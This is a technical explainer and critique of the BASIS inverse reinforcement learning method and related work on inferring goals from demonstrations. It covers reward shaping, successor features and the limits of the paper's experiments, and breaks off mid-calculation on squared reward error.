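# "Basis for Intentions": Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine's method for inferring goals from behaviour

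## Why goals are hard to infer from behaviour

BASIS is an algorithm for inferring what an agent wants by watching it act. In *Basis for Intentions* (2022), Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine proposed that a learner should first practise many tasks in an environment, each with a known reward, and then watch another agent pursue an unfamiliar goal there. The practice should give the learner components for building goals, so that it needs only a few observations to identify the new one.

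### The inverse problem

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state $s$, picks an action $a$, and lands in a new state $s'$ with a probability that depends only on $s$ and $a$. A reward function $r(s,a)$ scores each state and action, and so represents a goal. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the total reward along the way, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1: $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$

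Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a policy with a high expected return. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from demonstrations, which are records of a demonstrator's states and actions without the rewards, and looks for a reward function that explains them. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, suggested using IRL to learn a skill from an expert's example and to find out what a natural system is optimising. Economists have long worked on a version of the same problem, trying to infer preferences from workers' choices between job offers or doctors' choices between treatments. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that under standard assumptions the two fields use the same probabilistic model.

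IRL and imitation learning both start from demonstrations, so they are easy to confuse. Behavioural cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, fits a policy directly to the recorded actions without needing to represent a goal. This often works well in familiar situations. But Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* that a copied policy does not transfer to a changed environment, even when the task stays the same. For example, memorising a taxi driver's turns does not help someone find a new route when a bridge closes, but knowing that the driver wants the fastest legal route does.

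In *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018) compared behavioural cloning with inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in simulated houses, where an agent had to find objects and sometimes carry them to another room. With five demonstrations of a new task, behavioural cloning succeeded 4.3% of the time and IRL 65.4%. The gap probably overstates the benefit of inferring a goal by itself, because the IRL method also had a model of how actions moved the agent and saw every first-person view in the house, about 2,258 images on average.

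### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

A driver on an American highway might keep to the left lane because they like the lane itself, the speed of its traffic, or the distance from cars merging on the right. As long as the left lane offers all three, recordings of the driving can't show which one the driver wants. An assistant that takes over the driving still needs to know, because when the left lane is slow, the best lane depends on the driver's goal.

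Gleave and Habryka (2018) note in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even a reward of zero everywhere makes any demonstrations optimal, because every policy then earns the same return.

The zero reward is at least easy to spot and throw out. Potential-based shaping causes more trouble. Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and add the discounted change in potential to the reward for each step:

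$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a long run, the added terms cancel in pairs, leaving only $-\Phi$ of the starting state, which the agent cannot influence. Every plan from that state gains or loses the same amount, so the ranking of plans stays the same.

For example, suppose the potential is 10 in the left lane and 0 elsewhere, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Moving into the left lane then earns a bonus of 9, each further step there earns $-1$, and moving out earns $-10$. A driver who enters and stays forever collects $9 - (0.9 + 0.81 + \dots) = 0$, and one who enters and leaves on the next step collects $9 - 0.9 \times 10 = 0$. The rewards therefore imply no preference between lanes, even though someone reading a table of them would conclude that the driver loves entering the left lane and hates leaving it.

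In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that shaping of this kind always preserves the optimal policy, as does multiplying the reward by a positive constant. Conversely, they proved that any other change to the reward may alter the optimal policy, unless one assumes more about the environment.

### The maximum-entropy answer

Real demonstrators make mistakes, which is a further difficulty for any method that assumes perfect behaviour. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with mistakes and part of the ambiguity together. They described each path through the environment by its features, which are measurable properties such as miles of motorway or number of left turns. They then looked for a probability distribution over paths that reproduces the demonstrator's average feature totals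 and otherwise commits itself to as little as possible. In an environment without randomness the answer is

$$P(\text{path}) = \frac{\exp(\text{total reward of the path})}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Paths with equal reward are equally likely. A path whose total is higher by 1 is about 2.7 times as likely, and one whose total is higher by 3 about 20 times. A reward of zero no longer fits everything, because it predicts that the demonstrator wanders at random. A driver who takes the same route every morning is evidence against it.

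Later work mostly states the model for single actions. Kang writes it as

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp Q(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \exp Q(s,a')}, \qquad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sum_{a'} \exp Q(s',a')\Big]$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the expectation is taken over possible next states. An agent that chooses this way is soft-optimal, meaning that it is more likely to take better actions but not certain to.

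The logarithm in the second formula does real work. Imagine three equally good routes, where the first road out leads to a single route and the second to a fork between two. If $Q$ counts only the best continuation, the two roads look equally good, so the single route gets probability one half and the other two a quarter each. Ziebart and colleagues used this case against exactly that rule, which was the rival model in their paper. With the logarithm and no discounting, the road to the fork is worth $\log 2$ more, and each route gets a third. (*Basis for Intentions* credits the action-level rule to the 2008 paper, where it is the competitor.)

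Ziebart and colleagues tested the path model on GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles. On 7,403 trips held out for testing, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took. The overlap was 72.4% for the fastest route and 77.3% for the rival rule, so the path model was a small improvement over the rival.

What the model cannot do is remove shaping. Write $V(s)$ for the quantity $\log \sum_{a} \exp Q(s,a)$, the overall value of being in state $s$. The two formulas then rearrange to

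$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

Demonstrations reveal the policy $\pi$ but not the value function $V$. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, showed that $V$ can be any function, and that for each choice of $V$ exactly one reward function makes the observed policy soft-optimal. An environment with 100 states and 4 actions has 400 reward values to find. Knowing the demonstrator's policy completely still leaves 100 of them free, so more demonstrations of that policy do not help. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result from finite state and action spaces to much more general ones.

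The leftover ambiguity can matter when the environment changes. All the remaining reward functions produce the same behaviour in the environment where the demonstrator acted, but the last term averages over that environment's transitions. If the transitions change, the cancellation can fail, and two rewards that produced the same behaviour before can lead to different actions. The main attraction of IRL over imitation, that a goal carries over to new circumstances, therefore depends on a good choice among reward functions that fit the data equally well.

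Economists choose among the reward functions that fit the behaviour by assuming they already know the reward of one action in each state. Kang shows that the policy, the transition probabilities and the discount factor then determine the remaining rewards. In a classic study of bus maintenance, the action with the known reward was replacing the engine. Nobody has a known reward like this for a driver's lane preferences.

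### Features supplied by hand

Machine-learning researchers have also added assumptions until the data picks out one answer, which *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes as the common response to the problem. For years the usual assumption was a short list of features. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2004 paper with driving as its example, took the reward to be a weighted sum of features that the designer already knows:

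$$r(s,a) = w_1 f_1(s,a) + w_2 f_2(s,a) + \dots$$

For the highway driver, the features might be lane, speed and distance from merging cars. The learner then has to find three weights instead of hundreds of separate rewards, and most of the oddly shaped rewards are ruled out because no combination of the three features can express them. Wulfmeier, Ondruska and Posner (2015) observe in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward built on features also applies to any other scenario with the same features.

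A designer who lists the features beforehand has already done much of the inference. If the list leaves out distance from merging cars, the method will attribute the driver's caution to something else on the list, probably the lane. Gleave and Habryka say that for many tasks finding the features "may be the bulk of the problem", which would cancel the benefit of using IRL.

Levine had worked on the problem of choosing reward features a decade before BASIS. In *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010) gave their algorithm a large collection of simple component features, which it joined with logical "and" to build useful ones. For a driver, a constructed feature might be "in the left lane and with a car close behind". The algorithm kept the combinations that mattered to the demonstrated policy, and the researchers showed the resulting policies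 on a stretch of simulated highway that they had not used in training. In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011) learned the reward as a nonlinear function of the features instead of a weighted sum, together with how much each feature mattered, but a person still had to specify the component features.

Neural networks don't need hand-designed features, because they can compute a reward directly from an image. Wulfmeier and colleagues used this approach with maximum-entropy IRL. But a network flexible enough to represent almost any reward fully restores the original ambiguity, and Xu and colleagues call it notoriously difficult to recover a good reward this way from only a few demonstrations.

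### Learning from other inference problems

Meta-IRL tries to get the flexibility of a network together with the guidance of good features. The learner solves many IRL problems first and carries over what they have in common. Xu and colleagues looked for a set of starting parameters $\theta$ for the reward network from which a small adjustment would suit any one task:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i L_i^{\text{test}}\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla L_i^{\text{train}}(\theta)\big)$$

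For each task $i$, the inner part adjusts the reward with a step of size $\alpha$ to better fit some of the demonstrations. The outer part checks how well the adjusted reward explains other demonstrations of the same task. After training on 1,004 tasks in the simulated houses, the method succeeded on 77.3% of new tasks, against 65.4% for IRL from scratch. In houses not used in training, the success rates were 82.6% and 76.5%.

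Past experience did not automatically help. When Xu and colleagues trained one network on all the tasks in the ordinary way and then fine-tuned it, its success rate was 60.8%, lower than with no pre-training.

Meta-IRL needs demonstrations of earlier tasks, which can take a lot of work to collect. Gleave and Habryka built a small grid of cells containing gold, silver, lava and other terrain, with three goals that differed only in the value of gold and silver. Given 1,000 demonstrations of each of two goals, their method learned the third almost perfectly from two demonstrations, while standard IRL needed 50 or more. A planning program generated all the demonstrations without human effort, but people would have to spend time producing each one. Yu and colleagues' method also needs demonstrations of earlier tasks, but they can be mixed together without task labels, and the method can then infer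 a new reward from a single demonstration.

People can often guess a stranger's goal after a few seconds, and both Abdulhai and colleagues and Xu and colleagues cite the cognitive scientist Chris Baker's work on how they do it. Xu and colleagues attribute the skill to years of knowledge about how other people go about similar tasks, which is roughly what meta-IRL supplies. BASIS is instead based on the hypothesis that people narrow down the possible explanations using their own experience of pursuing goals. Someone who has driven knows what it is like to want speed, room to merge or a quiet lane, and will consider those explanations long before an arbitrary set of bonuses and penalties that happens to fit the behaviour. A learner can gather such experience by trial and error, without demonstrations, provided that somebody can write down rewards for the practice tasks.

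## How BASIS learns possible goals and infers a new one

BASIS splits every reward function into a part that all tasks in an environment share and a list of weights that differs from goal to goal. It learns the shared part through practice, so to infer a new goal it mainly has to find the weights.

### Goals as weighted sums

The shared part consists of cumulants, written $\phi(s,a)$. These are features of what an action in a state brings about at that step. The part that varies is the preference vector $w$, with one weight for each cumulant, and together they give the reward:

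$$r(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top w = \phi_1(s,a)\,w_1 + \phi_2(s,a)\,w_2 + \dots$$

An agent that picks fruit might have three cumulants, which record whether a step collects a red, an orange or a green fruit. An agent with $w = (1,0,0)$ is rewarded only for red fruit, and one with $w = (1,-1,0)$ is also penalised for orange. The reward is a weighted sum of features, as in Abbeel and Ng's work, but BASIS trains a neural network to compute the features $\phi$ instead of having people specify them.

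Rewards for single steps don't settle which way to walk when the fruit is some distance off. Successor features, written $\psi$, add up the cumulants that an agent can expect from now on if it takes action $a$ and then follows policy $\pi$:

$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\phi(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\,\phi(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2\phi(s_2,a_2) + \dots\big]$$

If a path leads to a red fruit on its third step and $\gamma = 0.9$, that fruit adds 0.81 to the red entry of $\psi$ at the start. The weights stay the same over time, so they come out of the sum, and the value of an action is

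$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w$$

Anyone who knows $\psi$ for a policy can therefore calculate how good that policy is for a different goal with one multiplication. This works for every reward in the span of the features, meaning every reward that is a weighted sum of them (*Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, 2025).

The name BASIS comes from this idea of a set of features that a learner can combine into goals. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a short summary on a personal website, Jaques calls the basis "a strong prior over the space of reasonable goals". The terms "basis" and "prior" are both slightly loose. In linear algebra, the members of a basis must be independent, so that only one set of weights gives each vector, but the training does not enforce this. A Bayesian prior assigns a probability to each goal, but the learner does not compute these probabilities.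 Its experience affects the goal it infers by shaping which rewards $\phi$ can express and where the search for $w$ begins.

### Practising with known rewards

In pre-training, each practice task $k$ comes with a reward function $r_k$. The learner draws a task, acts in the environment, and records the states, actions and rewards. It adjusts its networks and that task's preference vector $w_k$ to reduce three losses, each of which measures how far an equation is from holding.

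The soft Bellman loss teaches the learner to do the task. It compares the value of an action with the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state:

$$\psi(s,a)^\top w_k \approx r_k(s,a) + \gamma \log \sum_{a'} \exp\big(\psi(s',a')^\top w_k\big)$$

Apart from the $\psi^\top w_k$ in place of a single number for $Q$, this is ordinary reinforcement learning for a soft-optimal agent. (The equation for this loss in *Basis for Intentions* lists only the parameters of $\psi$ as trainable, but the pseudocode updates $w_k$ as well.)

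The reward loss ties the cumulants to rewards that the learner has been told:

$$\phi(s,a)^\top w_k \approx r_k(s,a)$$

The consistency loss then makes $\psi$ a running total of $\phi$:

$$\psi(s,a) \approx \phi(s,a) + \gamma\,\psi(s',a')$$

The consistency loss constrains each entry separately, whereas the Bellman loss constrains only their weighted sum. In a task that rewards red and orange fruit equally, a learner could predict values perfectly while counting every red fruit as orange. The consistency loss penalises this error if $\phi$ distinguishes the colours, and practice on a task that rewards only one colour pushes $\phi$ towards distinguishing them.

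The Bellman and consistency equations cannot both hold exactly for an agent that acts with some randomness, because the logarithm includes the bonus for having several good options, while $\psi$ counts only cumulants. Training can therefore satisfy the two equations together only approximately.

### Inferring a new goal

The learner then receives demonstrations of an unfamiliar goal, without rewards. It models the demonstrator as soft-optimal, with $\psi(s,a)^\top w$ as the value of each action.

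The new $w$ starts at the average of the practice vectors. Because the reward is linear in $w$, the first guess at the demonstrator's reward is the average of the practice rewards. The learner then adjusts $w$ and $\psi$ to make the demonstrated actions more probable, and keeps adjusting $\psi$ so that it stays consistent with $\phi$. Behavioural cloning also raises the probability of recorded actions, but here the same $w$ has to account for every step. The learned $w$ gives a reward, $\phi(s,a)^\top w$, for each state and action, including those the demonstrator never visited.

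Abdulhai and colleagues freeze $\phi$ during this phase. They cannot freeze $\psi$, because successor features depend on what the agent will do later. Suppose a path leads to a junction with red fruit on one side and orange on the other. For an agent that wants orange, $\psi$ at the start of the path predicts an orange fruit. A demonstrator who wants red will turn the other way at the junction, so the prediction for the same first step has to change to red. $\phi$ can stay the same because the fruit has not changed colour.

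Because $\psi$ is flexible, a large network could reproduce the demonstrated actions while barely changing $w$. The inferred reward would then contain little information about the demonstrator. Only the consistency loss pushes training to fit the actions by changing $w$. Abdulhai and colleagues impose this loss as a penalty, not an exact constraint, so $\psi^\top w$ may still predict the demonstrator's actions better than the reward $\phi^\top w$ can explain them.

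### One update by hand

This example, which is not from the paper, shows how an observed choice changes the weights. Going left collects a red fruit, going right collects an orange one, and either action ends the episode. The successor features, which stay fixed in this example, are $(1,0,0)$ for left and $(0,1,0)$ for right. With $w = (\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$, both actions have value $\tfrac13$ and probability 0.5.

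The demonstrator goes left. To make that choice more probable, the learner moves $w$ along the gradient of its log-probability, which is the $\psi$ of the chosen action minus the average $\psi$ of the available ones:

$$(1,0,0) - \big[0.5\,(1,0,0) + 0.5\,(0,1,0)\big] = (0.5,\,-0.5,\,0)$$

After a step of size 1, $w$ is about $(0.83, -0.17, 0.33)$. The values of the two actions now differ by 1, so left has probability $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$.

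The orange weight is now negative, although the demonstrator has given no sign of disliking orange fruit. Only the difference between the red and orange weights affects this choice, so adding 1 to both would not change the predicted behaviour. The green weight will stay at its starting value until the demonstrator faces a choice that involves green fruit.

For this reason, an inconsistency in the paper matters. "Basis for Intentions" describes $w$ as starting at the average of the practice vectors in its account of the method, but as starting at random in its introduction. With an average start, the learner's estimate of green's value reflects the practice tasks. With a random start, that estimate would be random too, and no number of choices between red and orange would correct it.

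A second step on the same observation raises the probability of left to 0.82. Further steps push it towards 1, and the weights keep growing because no finite $w$ is the best fit to a single observed choice. With very little data, the size of the weights depends partly on how many steps the learner takes.

### Learning the cumulants from other agents

Jaques and Levine had already worked on a method that learned cumulants from demonstrations, *PsiPhi-Learning* (Filos, Lyle and colleagues, 2021). In its setting, a learner receives rewards for its own goal and can see what other agents do, but doesn't know their goals. The main example is a self-driving car among human drivers. The method gives each of the other agents its own successor features $\psi^k$ and preference vector $w^k$, and all of them share one $\phi$.

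The learner first fits each agent's $\psi^k$ and $w^k$ to that agent's actions. It then estimates the cumulants from $\psi^k$, using $\phi(s,a) \approx \psi^k(s,a) - \gamma\,\psi^k(s',a')$. Filos and colleagues call this inverse temporal difference learning because researchers normally start with the cumulants and train the successor features to match them. On a small grid of coloured coins, the method produced cumulants that a person can interpret. One was most active at red coins, another at green and a third at yellow.

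Filos and colleagues tested the inferred rewards by training new agents on them. At a simulated roundabout, these agents earned 92% of what an agent trained on the true reward earned, compared with 81% for behavioural cloning. In a game played from raw pixels, inverse temporal difference learning reached only 35% and behavioural cloning 37%.

Even with unlimited data, the method could not recover the true reward exactly. Adding the same number to the value of every action in a state leaves the demonstrator's probabilities unchanged, so the fitted values may contain an arbitrary extra amount $F(s)$. Working backwards from values to rewards carries it along. Filos and colleagues prove that the recovered reward is

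$$\phi(s,a)^\top w^k = \frac{1}{\nu}\,r^k(s,a) + F(s) - \gamma F(s')$$

where $r^k$ is the agent's true reward and $\nu$ is its temperature, which is higher for an agent that chooses more randomly. The last two terms are the shaping that the maximum-entropy model also leaves undetermined. Sharing $\phi$ between agents does not remove it from any one agent's reward.

*PsiPhi-Learning* anticipates BASIS most directly in an experiment on whether a learner's own practice helps it to predict others. At the roundabout, the other cars left by the first or second exit, while the learner had to take the third and received new tasks during training. Behavioural cloning predicted a little over 80% of the other cars' actions on held-out data, and inverse temporal difference learning alone did about as well. When the learner's own rewards also trained the shared cumulants, accuracy rose to about 95%.

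All the methods had fitted the training data well, so practice seems to have helped the learner generalise to situations outside it. Knowledge of rewards may not be the whole reason, because the networks for $\phi$, for the learner and for the other cars shared their first layers, and extra driving could have taught those layers to represent traffic better. The result supports the hypothesis that a learner's own experience is useful for modelling others. It does not show that the learner recovers their rewards, because it concerns actions, and two rewards that differ only by shaping predict the same actions. Imitation may not need the reward anyway. *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy to match an expert's successor features directly, without learning a reward function.

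### How much a fixed basis settles

BASIS reverses the order of *PsiPhi-Learning*. The learner learns $\phi$ from known rewards and fixes it before seeing the demonstrator, so $\phi$ can no longer change to fit an arbitrary $F(s)$. If the fitted values contain such an $F(s)$, $\psi$ usually stops being a running total of $\phi$ and the consistency loss rises, unless the basis can itself express shaping. A basis whose only lane feature is "in the left lane" could not produce the shaped reward from the earlier driving example, but one with separate cumulants for entering the left lane, staying there and leaving it could, and demonstrations would not rule that reward out.

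Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) proved this formally in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, and no weighted sum of those features is a nonzero shaping term, then a soft-optimal demonstrator's policy determines the reward exactly. They also proved that an inferred reward is sure to give the right behaviour under slightly different transition probabilities only if it is correct up to a constant. With no restriction on the reward function, IRL from one demonstrator can never determine the reward up to a constant in an environment with more than one state. The inferred goal therefore needs some restriction of the kind BASIS learns to carry over reliably.

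The theorem assumes complete knowledge of the demonstrator's policy. With limited data, the number of features also matters. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* treats features as given, whether a designer or pre-training supplied them. It shows that in a deterministic environment the squared error in $w$ shrinks roughly as the number of features divided by the number of demonstrations, and that no method can do much better. The error in each direction of $w$ is weighted by how strongly that direction affects behaviour.

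Abdulhai and colleagues use 64 cumulants but only 3 or 10 practice tasks, depending on the environment. For each state and action, the reward loss gives one equation per task. With three tasks, it fixes three weighted sums of the 64 cumulants and leaves 61 directions with no direct link to a known reward. $w$ starts at the average of the practice vectors, which lies within the part that the rewards fix, but no constraint keeps it there as it is updated. So the claim that practice grounds the basis in known rewards is strongest for new goals that resemble mixtures of the practice goals.

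It is unclear whether using fewer cumulants helps. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) studied demonstrators who share a goal but act in different environments, and found that the reward is easier to identify when there are fewer features. But Filos and colleagues found that with too few cumulants their method could not express the differences between agents' goals. Performance held up fairly well with medium and large numbers, which they credited to a penalty that pushed unneeded weights towards zero.

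A demonstrator may also want something outside the span of $\phi$. Learned cumulants then fail in the same way as an incomplete list of hand-written features, and more demonstrations in the same environment would only estimate the wrong weights more precisely. A small gap can do only limited harm. Filos and colleagues show that if the best weighted sum misses the true reward by at most $\delta$ at each step, the resulting error in any given policy's value is at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an error of 0.1 per step can add up to an error of 1 in the value. The bound applies to the weights that best fit the true reward, but a learner that sees only actions may infer different ones.

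Even when the right features are present, the demonstrator has to make choices that reveal the features' weights. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that the directions of $w$ that behaviour cannot reveal depend on the environment and the features, not on the demonstrator's goal. The green weight in the worked example is one such direction, as long as the environment offers only red and orange. A different environment could reveal it, but that remedy has limits. Rolland and colleagues prove that, for unrestricted rewards, no number of demonstrators is enough if part of the state changes independently of everything anyone does. For example, a farmer's work will not show whether the farmer loves sunshine, because no action brings it about.

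The size of $w$ is a separate problem, because it depends on both how strongly a person prefers something and how consistently they choose it. In the theorem from *PsiPhi-Learning*, the true reward is divided by the temperature $\nu$. Someone who picks red over orange 73% of the time gets weights that differ by 1, and someone who does so 88% of the time gets weights that differ by 2. The second person may prefer red twice as strongly, or may have the same preference and choose more consistently. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour avoid this problem by assuming the temperature is known. Doubling all the weights leaves the best policy unchanged, so the ambiguity matters little if the learner only has to pursue the inferred goal. It matters more if the learner has to weigh that goal against drawbacks or against what somebody else wants.

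Abdulhai and colleagues describe $\phi$ as the same for all tasks, but an appendix shows that the network computing it also receives a label for the current practice task. The network could therefore achieve a low reward loss by producing different cumulants for each task while the preference vectors hardly differ. In that case, the learner would have little to build a new goal from during inference, when the label is all zeros and stands for none of the practice tasks. Training $\phi$ without the label would test this directly. Until that is done, the evidence that practice teaches reusable cumulants has to come from how well BASIS infers goals it never practised.

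## What the experiments measured and found

Abdulhai and colleagues tested BASIS in three simulated environments. In each, the learner practised several tasks and then watched a demonstrator with a different goal. Every demonstrator was an artificial agent, and the experiments used no human data.

### The environments

Fruit-Picking takes place on a grid with red, orange and green fruit, and the learner sees the grid as an image. Whenever the agent picks a fruit, another of the same colour appears in a random place, so there are always three of each. The learner practised three tasks, one for each colour. The new demonstrator had an 80% preference for red, 20% for orange and 0% for green, and earned a return of 40.

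In Highway, the agent drives a car on a three-lane road among other vehicles. The reward depends on a target speed, a target distance from the car in front, a preferred lane and avoiding collisions. The practice tasks covered only some combinations of these targets. The new goal was a following distance of 10 at 28 metres per second (about 100 km/h), and "Basis for Intentions" also mentions a preference for the left lane in its results. In Roundabout, the car must merge onto a roundabout while keeping to a target speed and a target distance from other vehicles.

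### The competing methods

Abdulhai and colleagues chose two published methods that counted as state of the art in 2022, and built a third themselves.

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, trained a single network to predict the value $Q(s,a)$ of each action. If the demonstrator is soft-optimal, these values determine both the policy and a reward for each step:

$$r(s,a,s') = Q(s,a) - \gamma \log \sum_{a'} \exp Q(s',a')$$

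With one demonstration per task, IQ-Learn performed at or near the expert's level on five simulated robots.

*Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints* (Kalweit, Werling and colleagues, 2020) introduced inverse Q-learning, which starts from how often the demonstrator takes each action. A soft-optimal agent that goes left 80% of the time and right 20% must value going left more than going right by $\log 4$, or about 1.4. The method collects these differences and subtracts the value of whatever comes next, which leaves the immediate reward.

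The third method, multi-task IRL, uses the same networks as BASIS but pre-trains them on demonstrations of other tasks instead of practising with known rewards. Abdulhai and colleagues built it because published meta-IRL methods generally assume small environments with discrete states.

IQ-Learn is still in use. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) picks it as a representative method for learning from demonstrations. But newer methods exist, including Jain and colleagues' successor-feature matching, so the results do not show how BASIS would rank today.

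Even by 2022 standards, the comparison may have understated how well IQ-Learn can perform. The baselines ran with BASIS's settings where those applied and with default settings otherwise. Garg and colleagues found that the defaults worked well except for the strength of the term that encourages random actions, which needed tuning. *IQ-Learn* also reports near-expert play or better on three Atari games from 20 demonstrations, so the method's poor results on a fruit grid are surprising. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that it had too few trajectories and could not explore enough possible rewards. Too little data can hurt IQ-Learn. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) found that it did badly on Atari when trained on only a tenth of a demonstration covering a single life in the game.

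### The results

The main measure is the value difference, which is the demonstrator's return minus the learner's, both scored by the true reward, so lower is better. Over 10 random seeds, BASIS had the lowest value difference in all three environments, and it beat the best baseline's final result with about a third as many demonstrations or fewer.

In Fruit-Picking, the value difference after 10,000 demonstrations was 15, the best result of any method. Since the demonstrator earned 40, the learner earned only about 25, or 63% as much.

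The second measure is the reward error, the mean squared difference between the inferred and true rewards. BASIS again had the lowest error in every environment. In Fruit-Picking, its error after 100 demonstrations was lower than the other methods' after 1,000. In Highway, its error after one demonstration was lower than any other method reached.

Abdulhai and colleagues also compared the agents' behaviour. Inverse Q-learning picked all three colours about equally often, while IQ-Learn and multi-task IRL came closer to the demonstrator's mix and BASIS came closest. On the highway, BASIS kept to the left lane 80% of the time and IQ-Learn 60%, and the other two methods showed no clear preference. Matching behaviour is weaker evidence about the reward, because an agent that had wrongly inferred a preference for fast traffic might also keep left.

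The main claims in "Basis for Intentions" are that BASIS recovers the reward up to 10 times more accurately than IRL with pre-training, and earns up to 15 times more true reward than imitation learning. These figures come from the most favourable comparisons, and a ratio of returns can be large simply because the weaker method earned almost nothing. In Fruit-Picking, for example, a return of 25 is about 15 times a return of 1.7. The ratio also depends on where zero is on the reward scale. A small bonus for every step of a fixed-length episode could add 20 to both returns without changing the best behaviour, but the ratio would fall to about 2.

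### What the practice contributed

Two ablations, experiments that remove part of a method, help show where the gains came from. One version of BASIS skipped the practice and learned successor features from the demonstrations alone. The other practised with an ordinary deep Q-network, which predicts one value per action, and then used behavioural cloning. Both did worse than the full method in all three environments.

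Even without practice, successor features matched or beat all three baselines in Fruit-Picking and Highway. The full method's lead over the baselines in those environments is therefore weak evidence that practice helps. The gap between the full method and the version without practice is better evidence. In Roundabout, which is more complex, the version without practice did poorly, while practice without successor features beat inverse Q-learning and multi-task IRL, so practice seems to have mattered more there.

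It is less clear why practice helped. A learner that practises gets better at interpreting its observations, finds out how the environment responds to its actions, and learns which events earn reward. Skipping practice removes all three benefits. The hypothesis behind BASIS is specifically about the experience of pursuing goals, so a sharper test would give another learner the same amount of time in the simulator but no information about rewards.

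The comparison with multi-task IRL comes closest to testing whether knowing the rewards during pre-training helps, because multi-task IRL pre-trains without them. But in Fruit-Picking, it had not reached the maximum reward on its practice tasks after as many environment steps as BASIS took. It may therefore have done worse than BASIS because it learned those tasks less well, regardless of whether knowing the rewards helps.

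### What "efficient" means

BASIS needs fewer demonstrations, but it does not reduce time in the simulator, and it requires practice tasks with known rewards, which IQ-Learn and inverse Q-learning do not. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off, arguing that simulated experience is easy to generate, whereas demonstrations may be prohibitively expensive if people have to provide them. That seems right where a good simulator already exists, but a graph with only demonstrations on the horizontal axis leaves out the practice BASIS needs.

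"Basis for Intentions" is also unclear about what counts as one demonstration. The description of the method defines the data as a set of trajectories, each a whole sequence of states and actions, but in the pseudocode "each demonstration" is a single transition, made up of one state and action and the next state and action. In the abstract, Abdulhai and colleagues claim accurate inference from fewer than 100 trajectories, but in a summary on Jaques's website they refer to "only 100 samples".

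If every method counts in the same way, the saving of two thirds holds whether the unit is a transition or an episode, but the total amount of data depends on the unit. With episodes of 100 steps, 10,000 transitions would be 100 episodes, a modest amount, while 10,000 episodes would be a lot for learning someone's preferences among three kinds of fruit.

The one-demonstration result in Highway depends even more on whether a demonstration is a whole episode or a single transition. An episode contains many choices about speed, distance and lane, while a transition contains only one choice, which cannot reveal all three preferences. If the learner saw only a transition, most of its accuracy must have come from practice and very little from the demonstrator.

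### Whether the measures test the inferred goal

Value difference is meant to measure how good the inferred reward is, but Abdulhai and colleagues describe the tested policy in two ways. They define the measure using a policy trained to optimise the inferred reward, whereas in their summary of the algorithm, the policy comes directly from $\psi$ and $w$. Testing the second policy is closer to testing imitation, because $\psi$ can adjust to fit the demonstrated actions even when the reward $\phi^\top w$ is poor.

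Training a new policy on the inferred reward would be a better test, though it can still mislead. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent does what the user wants while A is available, but chooses the user's least favourite option, C, when A disappears. The Fruit-Picking grid always has three red fruits, so a learner could get orange and green the wrong way round and lose little reward. Removing the red fruit after the demonstrations would expose the mistake.

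Reward error measures the reward directly, but it favours BASIS because BASIS fits its cumulants to true rewards during practice and so learns their scale. The other methods use only behaviour, which does not determine the reward's scale or any shaping. Abdulhai and colleagues do not discuss this advantage.

The equations in Kalweit and colleagues' inverse Q-learning only compare the actions available in a state, so adding 5 to the reward of every action there satisfies them equally well. Reward error therefore penalises the method for a constant that its equations don't determine, although Kalweit and colleagues say that it can recover the true reward of a soft-optimal expert.

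Squared error can also give odd verdicts. Suppose a method infers exactly twice the true reward. Its error at each step is

$$(2r - r)^2 = r^2$$

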